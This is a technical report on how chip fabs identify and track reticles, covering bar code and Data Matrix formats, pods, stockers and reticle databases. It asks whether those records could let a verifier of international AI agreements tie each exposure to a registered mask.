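# Reticle identification and tracking in chip fabs, and whether it could tie each exposure to a registered mask

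## What a reticle is, and why a verifier would want to know which one was used

A reticle, also called a photomask or mask, is a flat plate that carries the pattern for one layer of a computer chip. A lithography machine called a scanner shines light onto the plate and projects a shrunken image of the pattern onto a silicon wafer, repeating this until copies of the image cover the wafer. *Reticle Manufacturing*, a page from the inspection equipment maker KLA, also treats the three words as synonyms. "Reticle" is the usual term inside chip factories, or fabs.

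The pattern on a reticle determines what the scanner prints, so fabs put codes on reticles, store them in automated cabinets, track them in software and check their identity before exposure. These measures all exist to stop the fab from printing the wrong pattern by accident.

The resulting records could also help verify international agreements on AI. Several research groups have proposed agreements that would limit AI development by controlling the specialised chips it runs on. Such an agreement needs a verifier, an outside body that checks whether the companies or states that run the fabs (the operators) comply. If a fab's records reliably showed which reticle made each exposure, a verifier could compare them with a mask registry, a so far hypothetical list of every reticle the fab is allowed to use.

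### From plate to wafer

On standard scanners, the pattern on the reticle is four times larger in each direction than the image on the wafer. Each exposure prints an area called a field, which measures at most 26 by 33 mm on the wafer, or 104 by 132 mm on the reticle. A narrow band of light sweeps across the pattern as the reticle moves one way and the wafer moves the other way at a quarter of the speed. The wafer then steps to the next position and the sweep repeats. At full field size, a standard 300 mm wafer takes somewhat under a hundred exposures, counting the partial fields at its edge.

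A field can hold many small chips or a single large one. Nvidia's H100, the AI chip that several policy proposals use as a yardstick, covers about 814 square millimetres. The largest possible field covers 858, so one exposure prints one layer of one H100.

Each exposure changes a light-sensitive coating on the wafer. Other machines then develop the coating and etch, implant or deposit material according to the pattern, and the wafer goes back to a scanner for the next layer. An advanced chip needs several dozen of these rounds, each with its own reticle. Where the features are too fine for one exposure, the fab splits a layer across two or more reticles. All the reticles for one design make up its mask set. A single mask exposes many thousands of wafers, according to Semiconductor Technology from A to Z, an online reference work. Design & Reuse's *Mebes Data Verification* warns that one error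 in any mask of a set can jeopardise the whole chip programme.

An operator who wanted to print an entirely different chip in secret would need a complete second mask set and would have to run dozens of unregistered masks through the scanners for every batch of wafers, which is a lot of activity to hide. A secret variant of a permitted chip could need far fewer unregistered masks, because two versions of a design can share their transistor layers and differ only in a few layers of wiring.

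Reticles come in two main kinds. A deep-ultraviolet reticle is a quartz plate that lets light through except where a film absorbs it. Quartz would absorb extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) light, which has a much shorter wavelength, so an EUV reticle is a mirror built from many thin layers with an absorbing pattern on top. Contamination also affects EUV reticles differently, because a particle on the back can bend the clamped plate enough to cause focus and alignment errors on the wafer, as *EUV mask defectivity* explains. *EUV Reticles at the Inflection Point*, by Sayan, Rodriguez and colleagues at Intel, describes EUV as the manufacturing backbone at advanced nodes. Fabs still print the coarser layers of those chips with deep-ultraviolet light, so a verifier would need usable records from both kinds of scanner.

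### Lots, the host and the pass

Wafers move through a fab in lots, groups of up to 25 that share a carrier. The host, the factory software that instructs machines and receives their reports, holds a route for each product. For each lithography step, the route specifies the scanner settings and the reticle ID, the string of characters that identifies the plate. When a lot reaches that step, the host assigns it to a scanner, arranges for the right reticle to be there, and starts the job. The scanner reports back when it finishes.

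A pass is one lot exposed on one scanner with one reticle, and it is the natural unit to count. A full lot of 25 wafers, at 90 fields per wafer, gets 2,250 exposures in a single pass. Because they all use the same reticle, showing that every exposure used a registered mask in practice means showing that every pass did. A fab that starts 20,000 wafers a month on a process with 60 mask layers runs about 48,000 passes a month, which is a large but manageable number for a database.

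### What the verifier is trying to catch

A declared fab, open to inspection, might make phone processors and a permitted quantity of AI chips. The operator could print more AI chips than permitted without changing the building, the scanners, the power draw or the blank wafers, but the reticles used would be different.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues acknowledge part of this difficulty in their full draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (November 2025). They compare chip fabs with the missile plants that inspectors watched under the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, where a guard at the gate could weigh or x-ray any vehicle large enough to hold a missile. Chips are harder to monitor, they write, because their outward characteristics reveal little about what they do. They also argue that today's AI chips are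 easy to tell apart from others by their large high-bandwidth memory and their specialised circuits for multiplying matrices. Both points are right, but they apply at different stages of production. Manufacturers add the memory at packaging, after the last lithography step, and an operator hiding chips would try to keep them away from any packaging plant that inspectors watch.

The number of chips that would matter to a verifier is small by a fab's standards. The draft treaty would require monitoring of any cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100s. A wafer holds roughly 60 chips of H100 size, so one lot yields about 1,500, or 750 if half of them fail, which is still more than forty times the limit. Fourteen such lots, less than two percent of a month's wafers in the fab imagined above, would yield about 10,000 working chips. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*,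 estimate that satellites can reliably find data centres with at least that many chips but are much less reliable at finding smaller ones. Bare chips still need memory and packaging before they can train anything, and an agreement could monitor those steps separately. Even so, a check at the fab has to be able to notice individual lots.

In one real case, the fab itself may have been deceived. Huawei allegedly obtained more than two million chips from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC through front companies, according to *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule* adds that fabs had struggled to detect customers who misrepresented how powerful their designs were. Perfect reticle records would not have helped much, because they could have shown that TSMC used exactly the masks its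 customer had ordered, but not what the chips were or who was really buying them.

### What published proposals ask of fabs

The simplest measures concern capacity. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, suggest that inspectors look for EUV machines, which indicate how advanced a fab's chips can be, and use floor area or the number of lithography machines to put an upper bound on output. Inspectors could also take sample chips, perhaps midway through production, to check for any control mechanisms that an agreement requires, and the paper mentions continuous monitoring as an option. The evasion it lists against fab inspections is hidden manufacturing capability, but a declared fab could also misuse its declared capacity, and an upper bound on output would not reveal that.

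Other measures track the product. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes that firms register their production facilities with a central verifier and document every transfer and storage of components along the supply chain. Inside the fab, it proposes human inspectors, cameras, employee interviews and inventory audits, partly to check for unauthorised production. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) proposes a registry of advanced chips by unique ID, followed by a chain of custody. A registry of this kind would miss any chip that the operator never declared, which is the main reason to move the check upstream to the mask.

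The November 2025 draft treaty has the most extensive obligations. Under Article VI, a technical body would coordinate the tracking of all new AI chips from fabrication through testing, packaging and assembly until their installation in a declared facility. Production would halt wherever tracking is not feasible, and the treaty's governing council could cap annual output. Scher and colleagues leave the methods for monitoring a fab to an annex that negotiators would still have to write.

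A few proposals come close to addressing what a fab is printing. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) describes checks at choke points such as fabrication "to ensure that hardware matches expected designs", along with security measures and chain-of-custody requirements. It presents these as an outline of the problem rather than a solution. Scher and Thiergart mention mutual evaluation of chip designs and testing of finished chips. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) is the most explicit. It suggests that inspectors could verify that a fab is "only manufacturing authorized chip designs", which is in effect a design registry. It rates the technological readiness of fab surveillance and inspection as medium, meaning that real-world use would take significant effort.

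Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals in July 2026 and found that three included fab inspections and six included some form of production tracking. They judge that chip tracking, controls on transfers and a halt at any fab that resists tracking would together be technically sufficient today to keep new chips under control, since so few plants can make them. The option of a halt supports that judgement, because a closed fab makes no chips. The case for leaving fabs open is weaker, because tracking every AI chip from fabrication onward requires knowing which wafers carry AI chips, and the paper leaves such details to future work.

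None of the fab measures in these proposals uses reticle records. Mauricio Baker listed measures for monitoring fabs in 2023. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) surveys threats from chip design through manufacturing and concludes that no single technique gives enough protection. But the idea of tying exposures to registered masks is still undeveloped in print.

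### Five links from pattern to record

For a line in a fab's database to show that a pass used a registered mask, five things have to hold together:

1. **The registered pattern.** The registry entry describes a particular pattern, and someone has established that the pattern belongs to a permitted chip.
2. **The physical plate.** The plate in the fab carries that pattern, unaltered.
3. **The code on the plate.** The plate bears the code that the registry assigns to it, and no other plate bears the same one.
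4. **The code read by the scanner.** The scanner took the code from the plate it went on to expose, and did not simply accept an ID from the host.
5. **The entry in the exposure record.** The record for the pass shows the code that the scanner read, and nobody has changed it since.

A verifier would start from an entry and try to trace it back through the chain to a pattern. The fab's ordinary records mostly cover the code, its reading and the entry. They contain much less about whether the plate still carries the registered pattern, which needs a physical measurement. The chain also covers only exposures that have an entry, so a verifier would have to find any unrecorded exposure by other means.

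### Error and deception

Fabs designed their reticle checks to catch mistakes, such as a plate in the wrong slot or an outdated revision of a mask. Nobody is trying to conceal a mistake, so one independent check usually exposes it. A wafer with one wrong layer is also normally scrap, and the fab will find out at electrical test if not before.

Deliberate substitution has neither property. A hidden mask set would produce working chips, so no drop in yield would reveal it. The people who run the checks would know about it and might be under orders to help. The patent *Secure fingerprinting of a trusted photomask*, by Karve, Muthinti and colleagues, describes ways for a customer to make sure that a manufacturer neither used the wrong mask by mistake nor worked from an altered one.

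Fab security, too, is mostly designed to protect the owner from intruders. Lapedus (2020), in *Industry Pushes For Fab Tool Security Standards*, reported on two standards, then in preparation under the trade group SEMI, that aimed to protect fab equipment from cyberattacks, viruses and theft of intellectual property. But for a verifier, the possible adversary is the owner, who has the passwords, employs the engineers and decides which logs to keep.

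Proposals for AI agreements assume that this adversary is formidable. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, ask that verification work even against states determined to conceal violations, and Scher and Thiergart imagine governments willing to spend billions of dollars on subverting it. If the stocker, the host and the scanner log all show the same reticle ID, a fab looking for mistakes has three confirmations, but a verifier facing such an adversary may have only one, because a single operator controls all three systems and could have made them match.

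## The code on the reticle

The reticle ID that the stocker, host and scanner log comes from a mark near the edge of the plate. The customer chooses the ID, and the mask maker writes it on the plate along with the circuit pattern. UCSB Nanofab's *ASML Job Set Up Guide* tells users of the university's clean room to give the mask maker an ID and enter the same ID in the exposure job. The machine can then compare the ID on the plate with the one in the job.

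### The linear bar code

The older format is a row of bars in Code 39, a bar code also used on factory and warehouse labels. Nishikata's *Substrate for exposure, readout method and apparatus for the substrate, exposure apparatus*, a Nikon patent, describes Code 39 on reticles, along one side of the plate and outside the pattern area. The *Reticle Design Manual* (2007) from ASML, the largest maker of scanners, gives a complete layout for six-inch plates in the company's deep-ultraviolet machines of the time. Newer machines may differ in detail.

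Each character has nine elements: five clear bars and the four opaque spaces between them. Three of the nine are wide (0.45 mm) and six are narrow (0.2 mm), which makes every character 2.55 mm long. The order of wide and narrow elements determines which character it is. A gap of 0.2 mm separates one character from the next. An ID can have up to 12 characters, and an identical start and stop character goes at either end. Beyond these lie the quiet zones, blank stretches of chromium that set the code apart from its surroundings, 8 mm long at one end and 2 mm at the other. A full-length code therefore has 14 characters, 13 gaps and 10 mm of quiet zone:

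14 × 2.55 mm + 13 × 0.2 mm + 10 mm = 48.3 mm

The code is nearly a third as long as the plate's edge. Its bars are 5 mm tall, and their centre line runs 69 mm from the middle of the plate. The largest pattern a scanner can print extends 52 mm from the middle in that direction, so the code always lies outside the area that the scanner projects. The exposure leaves no copy of the code on the wafer, so an inspector cannot tell from a finished wafer which reticle codes the fab used.

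Twelve characters are few for a fab that has many thousands of reticles and encodes product, layer and revision in each ID. ASML therefore offers a 24-character option, which adds a second strip of the same size further along the same edge. Nikon's arrangement, as Nishikata describes it, is more flexible and uses one, two or three segments, depending on the length of the ID. The first segment starts with a percent sign, and the last ends with one. The reader scans one segment at a time until it finds the closing percent sign.

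ASML reserves two 25 by 8 mm areas on the opposite edge of the plate for text that technicians read to identify a reticle outside the machine.

### QR and Data Matrix codes

A linear code stores information in only one direction and takes up a lot of glass. With optional extra hardware and software, ASML's machines could also read QR codes, but only version 4 with error correction level H. A version 4 code has 33 by 33 cells. At 100 micrometres per cell, it is 3.3 mm across, or 4.1 mm with its blank margin, and covers about a fourteenth of the area of the linear strip. Level H is the highest of the four QR error correction levels and allows a reader to reconstruct the full content even if roughly 30 percent of the symbol is unreadable.

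The QR code may be placed near either the left or the right edge of the plate. A plate with the QR code on the left can also carry a linear code. When both are present, the scanner identifies the plate by the linear code, so an inspector with a handheld QR reader could read a valid code that the scanner never used. A registry would have to list every mark on the plate, including the text, and state which one identifies the plate.

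EUV reticles use a different square symbol, called Data Matrix. SEMI (2005) specified it in the T16 standard, which it reapproved in 2022. The symbol goes on the pattern surface of the plate and includes error correction. T16 fixes the symbol's geometry and position but not how the fab formats the information inside, so two fabs can both follow the standard and still name their reticles in incompatible ways. A registry that covers several fabs would need its own numbering scheme, or at least a prefix for each fab. ISO/IEC's *Data Matrix bar code symbology specification* (2024) gives the general rules for Data Matrix, such as how to encode characters and correct errors.

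Makers of EUV reticle pods have designed them with this symbol in mind. An EUV reticle travels in an inner pod inside an outer one, and stays in the inner pod when it enters the exposure machine. Ota, Yonekawa and colleagues (2010), in *Evaluation results of a new EUV reticle pod based on SEMI E152*, tested a pod whose inner baseplate has a window for the Data Matrix symbol, so a scanner can read the code while the inner pod is closed. That would also suit an inspector, since opening a pod exposes the reticle to particles. This arrangement looks likely to last, since SEMI's *Specification for Mechanical Features of 6x12 EUVL Pod for 6x12 Reticles* (2024), a work plan for pods that would hold much larger reticles, also lists baseplate features for a Data Matrix.

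The public evidence is thinner for current Nikon and Canon machines. Nikon's patents show bar codes on both optical and electron-beam reticles, but a company may not sell what it patents. *Canon Stepper Reticle Guide* (Keil, Khomchentko and colleagues, 2012) gives instructions for an older machine at the Technical University of Denmark, a stepper, which exposes the whole field at once instead of sweeping across it. The mask supplier puts a bar code on every reticle, but this stepper has no bar code reader. A bar code on a reticle is therefore no evidence that any machine has read it, and a verifier would need to check each machine for a reader.

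Chip makers can add their own identifying marks. The TSMC patent *Photomask including fiducial mark, method of patterning the photomask* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2021) describes a fiducial mark (a reference point for locating things on the plate) that also carries identifying information about the photomask. It too sits outside the pattern region.

### How reads fail

A failed read can produce no ID or the wrong one. A wrong ID is more serious because the record can still look normal.

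Code 39 has some built-in protection against misreads because every valid character has exactly three wide elements. If a speck of dirt or a flaw in the chromium makes one narrow element look wide, the character has four, and the reader can reject it. Mistaking one valid character for another takes at least two errors that cancel out, such as one narrow element that looks wide and one wide element that looks narrow. A wide bar is 250 micrometres wider than a narrow one, so only a large defect could make one look like the other. ASML allows no defect over 30 micrometres anywhere in the code area, including the quiet zones. But it notes that mask makers do not normally inspect this part of the plate, and advises that they should.

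Low contrast can make a code reader fail even when every bar is the right width. Udagawa, Okino and Hirayanagi (2004), in *Microlithography reticles including high-contrast reticle-identification codes*, a patent application from Nikon, describe this problem on electron-beam reticles, where the mask maker etches the bars into silicon as shallow troughs. The bottom of each trough and the surface around it are smooth, so light scatters back to the detector only from the edges. Wide and narrow bars both have two edges, so a wide bar gives no stronger signal. The resulting signal is a row of similar spikes, which makes the code easy to misread. They propose filling each bar with many fine lines, too closely spaced for the reader's optics to separate, so that the whole bar scatters light and a wide bar gives a broader signal than a narrow one. For glass reticles, the camera maker Basler warns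 that the glass can produce intense glare under standard lighting, and recommends light along the camera's axis or polarised light.

In other cases the code is fine and the machine has the wrong settings. Before Nishikata's percent signs, a technician had to set a switch on the reader to the number of segments on the plate. If the setting was too low, the reader stopped early and sent the host a shortened ID as if it were complete, which Nishikata says could cause considerable damage in production. Machines with older software cut ASML's optional 24-character IDs to the first 12 characters, so two reticles whose IDs differ only in the second half look the same. ASML therefore advises a fab to adopt the long format everywhere or not at all. Each machine looks for a QR code in only one of the two permitted places and does not try to read one in the other.

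A verifier who compares logs from several machines would therefore expect some innocent discrepancies, since old software can shorten an ID and a scratched plate can leave a gap. The fab also needs a way to keep working when a code is missing. RIT SMFL's *ASML Stepper* (2022), written for a teaching fab at Rochester Institute of Technology, tells users to type in the ID by hand each time they load a reticle that has no bar code. The reticle ID in the job then does not come from a scan of the plate. An exposure record is much more useful to a verifier if it distinguishes typed IDs from scanned ones.

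### How much a code can hold

A verifier might want to put something stronger than an ID on the plate, such as a cryptographic proof that the registry issued the ID. Whether this is possible depends first on how much information fits.

A string of *n* characters from a set of *k* symbols can carry up to *n* × log₂ *k* bits. ASML's linear code allows 41 symbols: ten digits, 26 capital letters, the space, and the signs %, +, $ and -. Each character can therefore carry about 5.36 bits, so the 12-character code holds up to 64 bits and the 24-character code up to 129. The QR option adds the slash and the full stop, but ASML limits it to 24 characters, so it can hold only slightly more than the 24-character linear code.

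Identifying a reticle takes up little of the code. Six characters from a set of 41 give about 4.75 billion combinations, probably far more than the number of reticles that exist. If a registry assigned six-character serial numbers, the rest of the code would be free for other uses.

| Format | Characters | Capacity | Free after a six-character name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear bar code | 12 | 64 bits | 32 bits |
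| Linear bar code, long option | 24 | 129 bits | 96 bits |
| QR code within ASML's limit | 24 | 130 bits | 98 bits |

Fabs prefer names that mean something to their staff. One reticle listed in UCSB Nanofab's *ASML Stepper 3* has the ID UCSBMARKS26, which uses 11 of the 12 available characters. To put serial numbers in the ID, a registry would have to persuade fabs to give up their naming schemes, or to keep a separate table that translates serial numbers into familiar names.

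The free space is enough for an authentication tag, a short string that the verifier calculates from the ID with a secret key and adds to the code. Anyone without the key can only guess the tag, and a guess at six characters succeeds about once in 4.75 billion tries. The operator can test a guess only by submitting it to the verifier, so even the 12-character code could hold an adequate tag. A tag that short would be too weak for many other uses of cryptography, where a computer can test billions of guesses in seconds.

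Whoever checks a tag needs the secret key, so if the scanner did the checking, the key would be inside a machine that the operator owns. Digital signatures avoid this by using two keys, a private one that creates the signature and a public one that anybody can use to check it. But signatures are long. The common elliptic-curve schemes produce 512-bit signatures, which would take 96 characters of ASML's linear code, four times the longest ID that the machine accepts. The QR symbol would be too small even without ASML's character limit, since version 4 at level H holds only 288 bits of data.

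Data Matrix is less restrictive. Its general rules permit symbols of many sizes, and a square of 36 by 36 cells can hold 86 bytes, which is enough for the 64-byte signature. The maker of an EUV scanner would have to confirm whether it would accept a symbol of that size and content. A simpler solution is to store the signature in the registry next to the ID and leave the plate unchanged. The code then only has to be long enough to find the right entry, and every existing format meets that requirement.

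### A name that anyone can copy

The checks built into bar codes are meant to catch reading errors, and they don't stop a forger. Rosenthal's *Reticle bar code and method and apparatus for reading same*, a 1980s patent that belonged to the early stepper maker GCA, describes an unusually careful code. Every character must have three bars of each kind, and the total width of one kind must satisfy a parity rule. The code also includes a check character. The computer adds up the values of all the other characters, divides by 64, and compares the remainder with the check character on the plate. If a smudge has changed one character into another, the two will almost certainly differ. But the rule is public, so a forger could calculate the correct check character for a false ID. Anyone who follows the QR or Data Matrix standard can likewise generate valid error correction for a false ID.

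A secret tag adds little protection against invented IDs. An operator could not give a made-up ID a valid tag, but even without the tag, a verifier with the registry would notice at once that the ID was not listed.

The tag cannot prevent copying. It depends only on the ID and the key, so anyone who can copy the ID from a registered reticle onto another reticle can copy the tag too, and both will pass every check there. A digital signature has the same weakness, because it proves only that the registry once approved a certain string, not that the string is on the right reticle. Car number plates are limited in the same way, since the police can look up a number and find a properly registered car that may not be the one in front of them.

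Any mask shop that could make a secret reticle could also put a flawless copy of a registered code on it. The narrowest bar in ASML's linear code is 200 micrometres wide, and a QR cell is 100 micrometres wide. Keil and colleagues report that the laser writer used for their stepper's reticles is guaranteed to write features as small as 0.7 micrometres, and reticles for advanced chips need much finer features.

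Calculating the tag from the ID and the design file together would tie it to the pattern, but it would not help a verifier detect a tag copied onto a plate with a different pattern. The verifier would have to recalculate the tag from the pattern measured on the plate, and a measurement never reproduces the design file exactly. Lines on a real mask have slightly rounded corners and small errors in width, and a cryptographic tag changes completely if a single bit of its input changes. The verifier would instead have to compare the measured pattern directly with the registered file, allowing for those small errors. That comparison would reveal a wrong pattern without the tag, so the code would be needed only to identify which file to fetch.

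The code therefore identifies a reticle but does not authenticate it. Authentication requires something the operator cannot write at will, such as physical irregularities in the plate itself. The bar code formats also do not prevent two plates from having the same ID. Uniqueness depends on the people who assign the IDs and the mask makers who write them. A registry could assign the IDs instead and give every physical plate its own, including replacement copies of the same mask.

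Even a code that anyone can copy makes deception harder. If an operator puts a registered ID on a secret reticle, two reticles share that ID, and the fab's databases then have to record the storage, movement and use of both as if they were one.

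## Pods, stockers and the reticle database

A large fab may own more than 10,000 reticles, and a scanner can't print while it waits for one. Fabs therefore record where each reticle is from the day it arrives until they scrap it. These records are also useful to a verifier. A reticle has to leave storage before a scanner can use it to expose a wafer, so its movements should match the exposures that the fab reports.

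How much that agreement proves depends on where the entries come from. A sensor may have read the code on the plate, or only the label on its container. In other cases, a person typed the entry or the software filled in an assumed value.

### Arrival from the mask shop

A reticle travels in a pod, a sealed carrier that keeps particles off it. Pods for deep-ultraviolet reticles usually have a door in the base that opens only on a matching machine port, keeping room air out. This design is called SMIF (standard mechanical interface). The common RSP150 pod holds one six-inch reticle, and SEMI (2017) also lists a specification for the MRSP150, which holds several.

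SEMI's E152 standard specifies the double pod for EUV reticles. The mask shop puts the reticle in the metal inner pod, closes the outer pod around it and adds packaging for shipping, according to *Protecting and Transporting Extreme*, a guide from the pod maker Entegris. At the fab, reticles go in and out of their pods many times a day. The two pods separate at the scanner, where the outer one stays at atmospheric pressure, according to *EUV Masks*, a mask maker's web page.

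Many pods have a radio-frequency identification (RFID) tag, a small chip with an antenna that sends a stored number to a nearby reader. The reader does not need a line of sight, so a shelf or a machine port can identify a pod automatically. On an EUV pod, the tag has to go on the outer pod because a closed metal inner pod would block the signal. The tag stays behind with the outer pod when the reticle enters the scanner.

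A tag identifies the pod, and the software looks up which reticle should be inside. The chip maker Infineon developed its own tag system in Dresden and used it to stop assigning every reticle to a fixed box, which saved money and time and reduced particles. But once reticles can change boxes, every change has to be recorded in the database, or the software will look up the wrong reticle.

Nikon engineers addressed this problem three decades ago. *Exposure apparatus* (Nakahara, Nakajima and Tsuruya, 1995) describes an exposure machine with a shelf of reticle cases, each with a bar code on a removable label. A reader moves up and down the shelf and scans the labels. If the machine relied on the labels alone, a reticle in the wrong case would lead it to expose wafers with the wrong pattern, so a second reader scans the reticle itself on its way to the exposure position. The computer compares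 the two codes with the ID that the technician entered and displays an error if the three do not all match.

The technician can then reject the reticle, or correct the data and let the exposure go ahead. This is sensible in a fab that is looking for mistakes, because a badly printed label may have caused the mismatch. A verifier would need the machine to keep the original readings as well as the corrected ones, because otherwise a corrected mismatch would look the same as a match in the records.

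After unpacking a new reticle, the fab inspects it for damage and contamination and enters it in the reticle management system. Fabs rarely publish what these systems record, but *Reticle management system* (Wiesler and Mariano, 2006) lists the fields of one design in detail. It is a patent, US 7,058,627, that belonged to the equipment maker Brooks Automation. The entry for a reticle includes its ID, its location, the carrier that holds it, the date and time it entered use, and the user who created the entry. The patent's claims also list the number of inspections so far and the date, place and inspector of the latest one. These inspection fields show that somebody reported an inspection, but they contain no measurement of the pattern.

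In this design, the data on a new reticle come from the stocker in which staff first place it. The stocker can detect the plate and may be able to read its code, but it cannot identify who made it. A verifier could compare new entries with the mask shop's shipping records, and any plate that appears in only one of the two would need an explanation. This comparison is most useful if the mask shop is an independent company. Some large chip makers produce their own masks and so control both sets of records.

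### Two kinds of stocker

A bare-reticle stocker stores plates without their pods, which takes up much less room. Its robot has to handle each plate individually, so the machine can also read each plate's code. A pod stocker keeps reticles in their pods, ready for delivery. Both can scan their shelves, but Wiesler and Mariano note that a pod stocker can typically confirm only which pod is in each place. A bare-reticle stocker can confirm which reticle is there.

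A fab can get around this limit by moving the pod. In the patent's automated version, the management system sends a pod to a bare-reticle stocker, which scans the contents, and then returns the pod to its original place. SEMI E109 also gives the host a standard way to verify pod IDs and contents at the machines that handle reticles, according to *Introduction to the SEMI E109 Standard*.

In 2008 Infineon qualified a stocker for more than 3,000 masks at its Dresden fab, which processes 200 mm wafers. DMS Dynamic Micro Systems developed the stocker to Infineon's requirements, and it accepts both Nikon cases and SMIF pods. Very dry air flows over the masks to prevent haze, a deposit that can build up over thousands of exposures. The reticle management software iCADA-RSM controls the stocker remotely, and exposure machines can request masks directly. A verifier could compare these requests with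 the stocker's log of deliveries, but both records would come from systems that Infineon ran.

A current commercial model, Brooks' *GuardianPro-X Reticle Stocker and Pod Buffer*, combines the two kinds of storage, with room for up to 2,496 reticles in purged compartments and up to 68 pods in a fast-access buffer. If a mask set has 60 reticles, one machine can hold about 41 sets. A hidden set would take up less than three percent of the space, so a verifier could not expect to notice it from how full the stocker looks.

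The GuardianPro-X stocker has manual ports for staff and can also have ports for overhead vehicles. The transport system can record where a vehicle takes a pod, but if a person removes one through a manual port, the stocker can record only that it left, not where it went. A fully automated fab should need the manual ports only occasionally, so a verifier could reasonably ask for seals or cameras on them.

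### Reservation and delivery

Before a lot reaches a lithography step, the host notifies the reticle management system which reticle the lot will need and where. In Wiesler and Mariano's design, the system uses this to make a move plan. Each line gives a reticle ID, a carrier, a storage location in a particular stocker, and a date and time. The plan records intended moves, which no sensor has yet confirmed. A verifier could still use it, because a reticle that reached a scanner without a reservation would stand out. But each new plan updates or replaces the last one, so the fab would have to be told to keep the old ones.

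A person can also request a reticle directly. The stocker takes it off the shelf and delivers it to a port near the user, who must declare its purpose: processing, inspection, cleaning, repair, replacement of the pellicle (the thin film that protects the pattern from dust), or removal from service. The stocker can detect that the reticle has left the shelf, but the system does not verify the declared purpose.

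How long should a delivery take? Murray and Miller (2003), in *Automated Reticle Handling*, simulated this for IBM's first fab for 300 mm wafers, which expected to make a wide range of products and might need tens of thousands of different reticles. IBM could store most of them in one remote area, which would free valuable floor space near the scanners, or spread them among the bays where the scanners stood. The simulation included the tracks, vehicles, stockers and ports. In one analysis, each scanner needed five new reticles an hour. Every run had two hours to settle down and then at least ten hours of data collection. The best layouts of each kind gave these results:

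| | Central storage | Storage in the bays |
|---|---|---|
| Reticles already in the right bay when needed | 20.8% | 88.7% |
| Deliveries that required a move between bays | 79.2% | 11.3% |
| Time between bays, averaged over all deliveries | 3.32 min | 0.63 min |
| Average time within the bay | 3.6 min | 5.7 min |
| Average total delivery time | 6.92 min | 6.33 min |

Storage in the bays was faster by a little over half a minute, although its deliveries took longer within the bay because most reticles there were stored without pods. A vehicle had to bring an empty pod to the bare-reticle stocker, which put the reticle in the pod, before the pod could go to the scanner. Central storage avoided this delay only if the fab had loaded the right reticles into pods in advance. It also needed special vehicles that carried two pods at a time, because running enough single-pod vehicles caused congestion.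 IBM chose storage in the bays for a system that would manage more than 10,000 reticles.

The study was about delivery speed and did not test whether the right reticle arrived. Its delivery times could still support a rough plausibility check. If the records showed a reticle leaving a stocker and being used to expose wafers in another bay a few seconds later, at least one entry would be wrong. A long gap is harder to interpret, because a reticle can be away from the stockers for hours and still be where it should be. Murray and Miller describe three places for storage: bare-reticle stockers for the long term, pod stockers for reticles needed soon, and a buffer inside the scanner for those needed immediately.

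### Return and scrapping

When a reticle comes back, the stocker detects a new item and records where it put it. If the user declared at the start that the reticle was going out for processing, it is available again at once. If the user declared any other purpose, Wiesler and Mariano's system puts the reticle in a validation queue, and a qualified person must service it before anyone can retrieve it for another use. The queue is meant to stop a dirty or damaged plate from going back into production. It doesn't check that the same plate came back, although a bare-reticle stocker could at least read the code again.

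The database also records how many times the reticle has left and entered storage, when it was last retrieved and returned, and by whom. The fab has practical reasons to keep some of these figures accurate, because the system also stores limits, such as the maximum number of uses between cleanings. But a verifier could not use totals and latest dates to determine where a reticle was on a particular day three months ago. For that, the fab would need a log that adds a line for each movement and never overwrites an earlier one.

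Scrapping leaves the weakest physical evidence. The user declares that the reticle is leaving service, and the stocker detects that it has left the shelf. Neither event shows that anyone destroyed it. A surviving reticle could print more of a permitted chip than the operator declares, without appearing in any current inventory. A registry would therefore have to treat a scrapped reticle as still existing until an inspector had taken it away or seen it destroyed.

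### When the databases disagree

In Wiesler and Mariano's design, each stocker has its own controller and database of the reticles or pods inside. A central controller requests these data from every stocker and copies them into a central database for the whole fab. The host and the staff work through the central system.

The two levels can disagree for ordinary reasons. A reticle may have moved since the central controller's last query, or a stocker may have lost its connection. Someone may have removed a plate by hand while clearing a fault. Staff can also change entries, since the system described in the patent lets supervisors recover from serious errors and alter some information.

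Scanning the shelves corrects errors in the database. If the central database places a reticle on a shelf that a scan finds empty, the stocker corrects its own list, and the central controller then copies the correction. The patent describes a similar process for starting up the whole system. The central controller initially treats every reticle as out of the system, has all the stockers scan their shelves, and fills its database with the results.

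Correcting the records to match the shelf works well for production, because the shelf is a better guide to where a reticle is than an old entry. But the correction can erase a discrepancy that a verifier would want to investigate, so the fab would need to save both databases before each reconciliation, along with the scan results. The verifier would also want to ask about an unusual number of restarts.

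The scan covers only reticles in stockers, not those in lithography scanners, in cleaning machines or on somebody's desk. In a pod stocker, it may confirm only the pods, not the reticles inside them. A reticle that has never entered a stocker will not appear in a database built from stocker records.

Even so, a full inventory at a time the verifier chooses would be a valuable check. If an operator had copied a registered code onto a second plate, the scan might find both plates in bare-reticle stockers with the same ID. To avoid that, the operator would have to keep the second plate outside the stockers, where it would be harder to use regularly without people noticing. The scans would have to run at the same time, or plate movements would have to stop until the scans finished, so that nobody could move a plate from an unscanned stocker to one already scanned.

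### The larger EUV mask

The equipment for storing and moving reticles will have to change if the industry adopts a larger mask. The newest EUV scanners, called High NA, print finer features, but with a standard six-inch mask they cover only half the usual field, or about 429 square millimetres. A chip the size of an H100 does not fit, so the fab has to print it in two halves and stitch them together. The halves usually have different patterns, so each needs its own reticle, and a mask registry would have to record that both belong to the same layer of one chip. A 6-by-12-inch mask restores the full field. The industry at first rejected this option because keeping the existing equipment would be cheaper, according to Bits&Chips' *ASML throws weight behind bigger EUV masks*.

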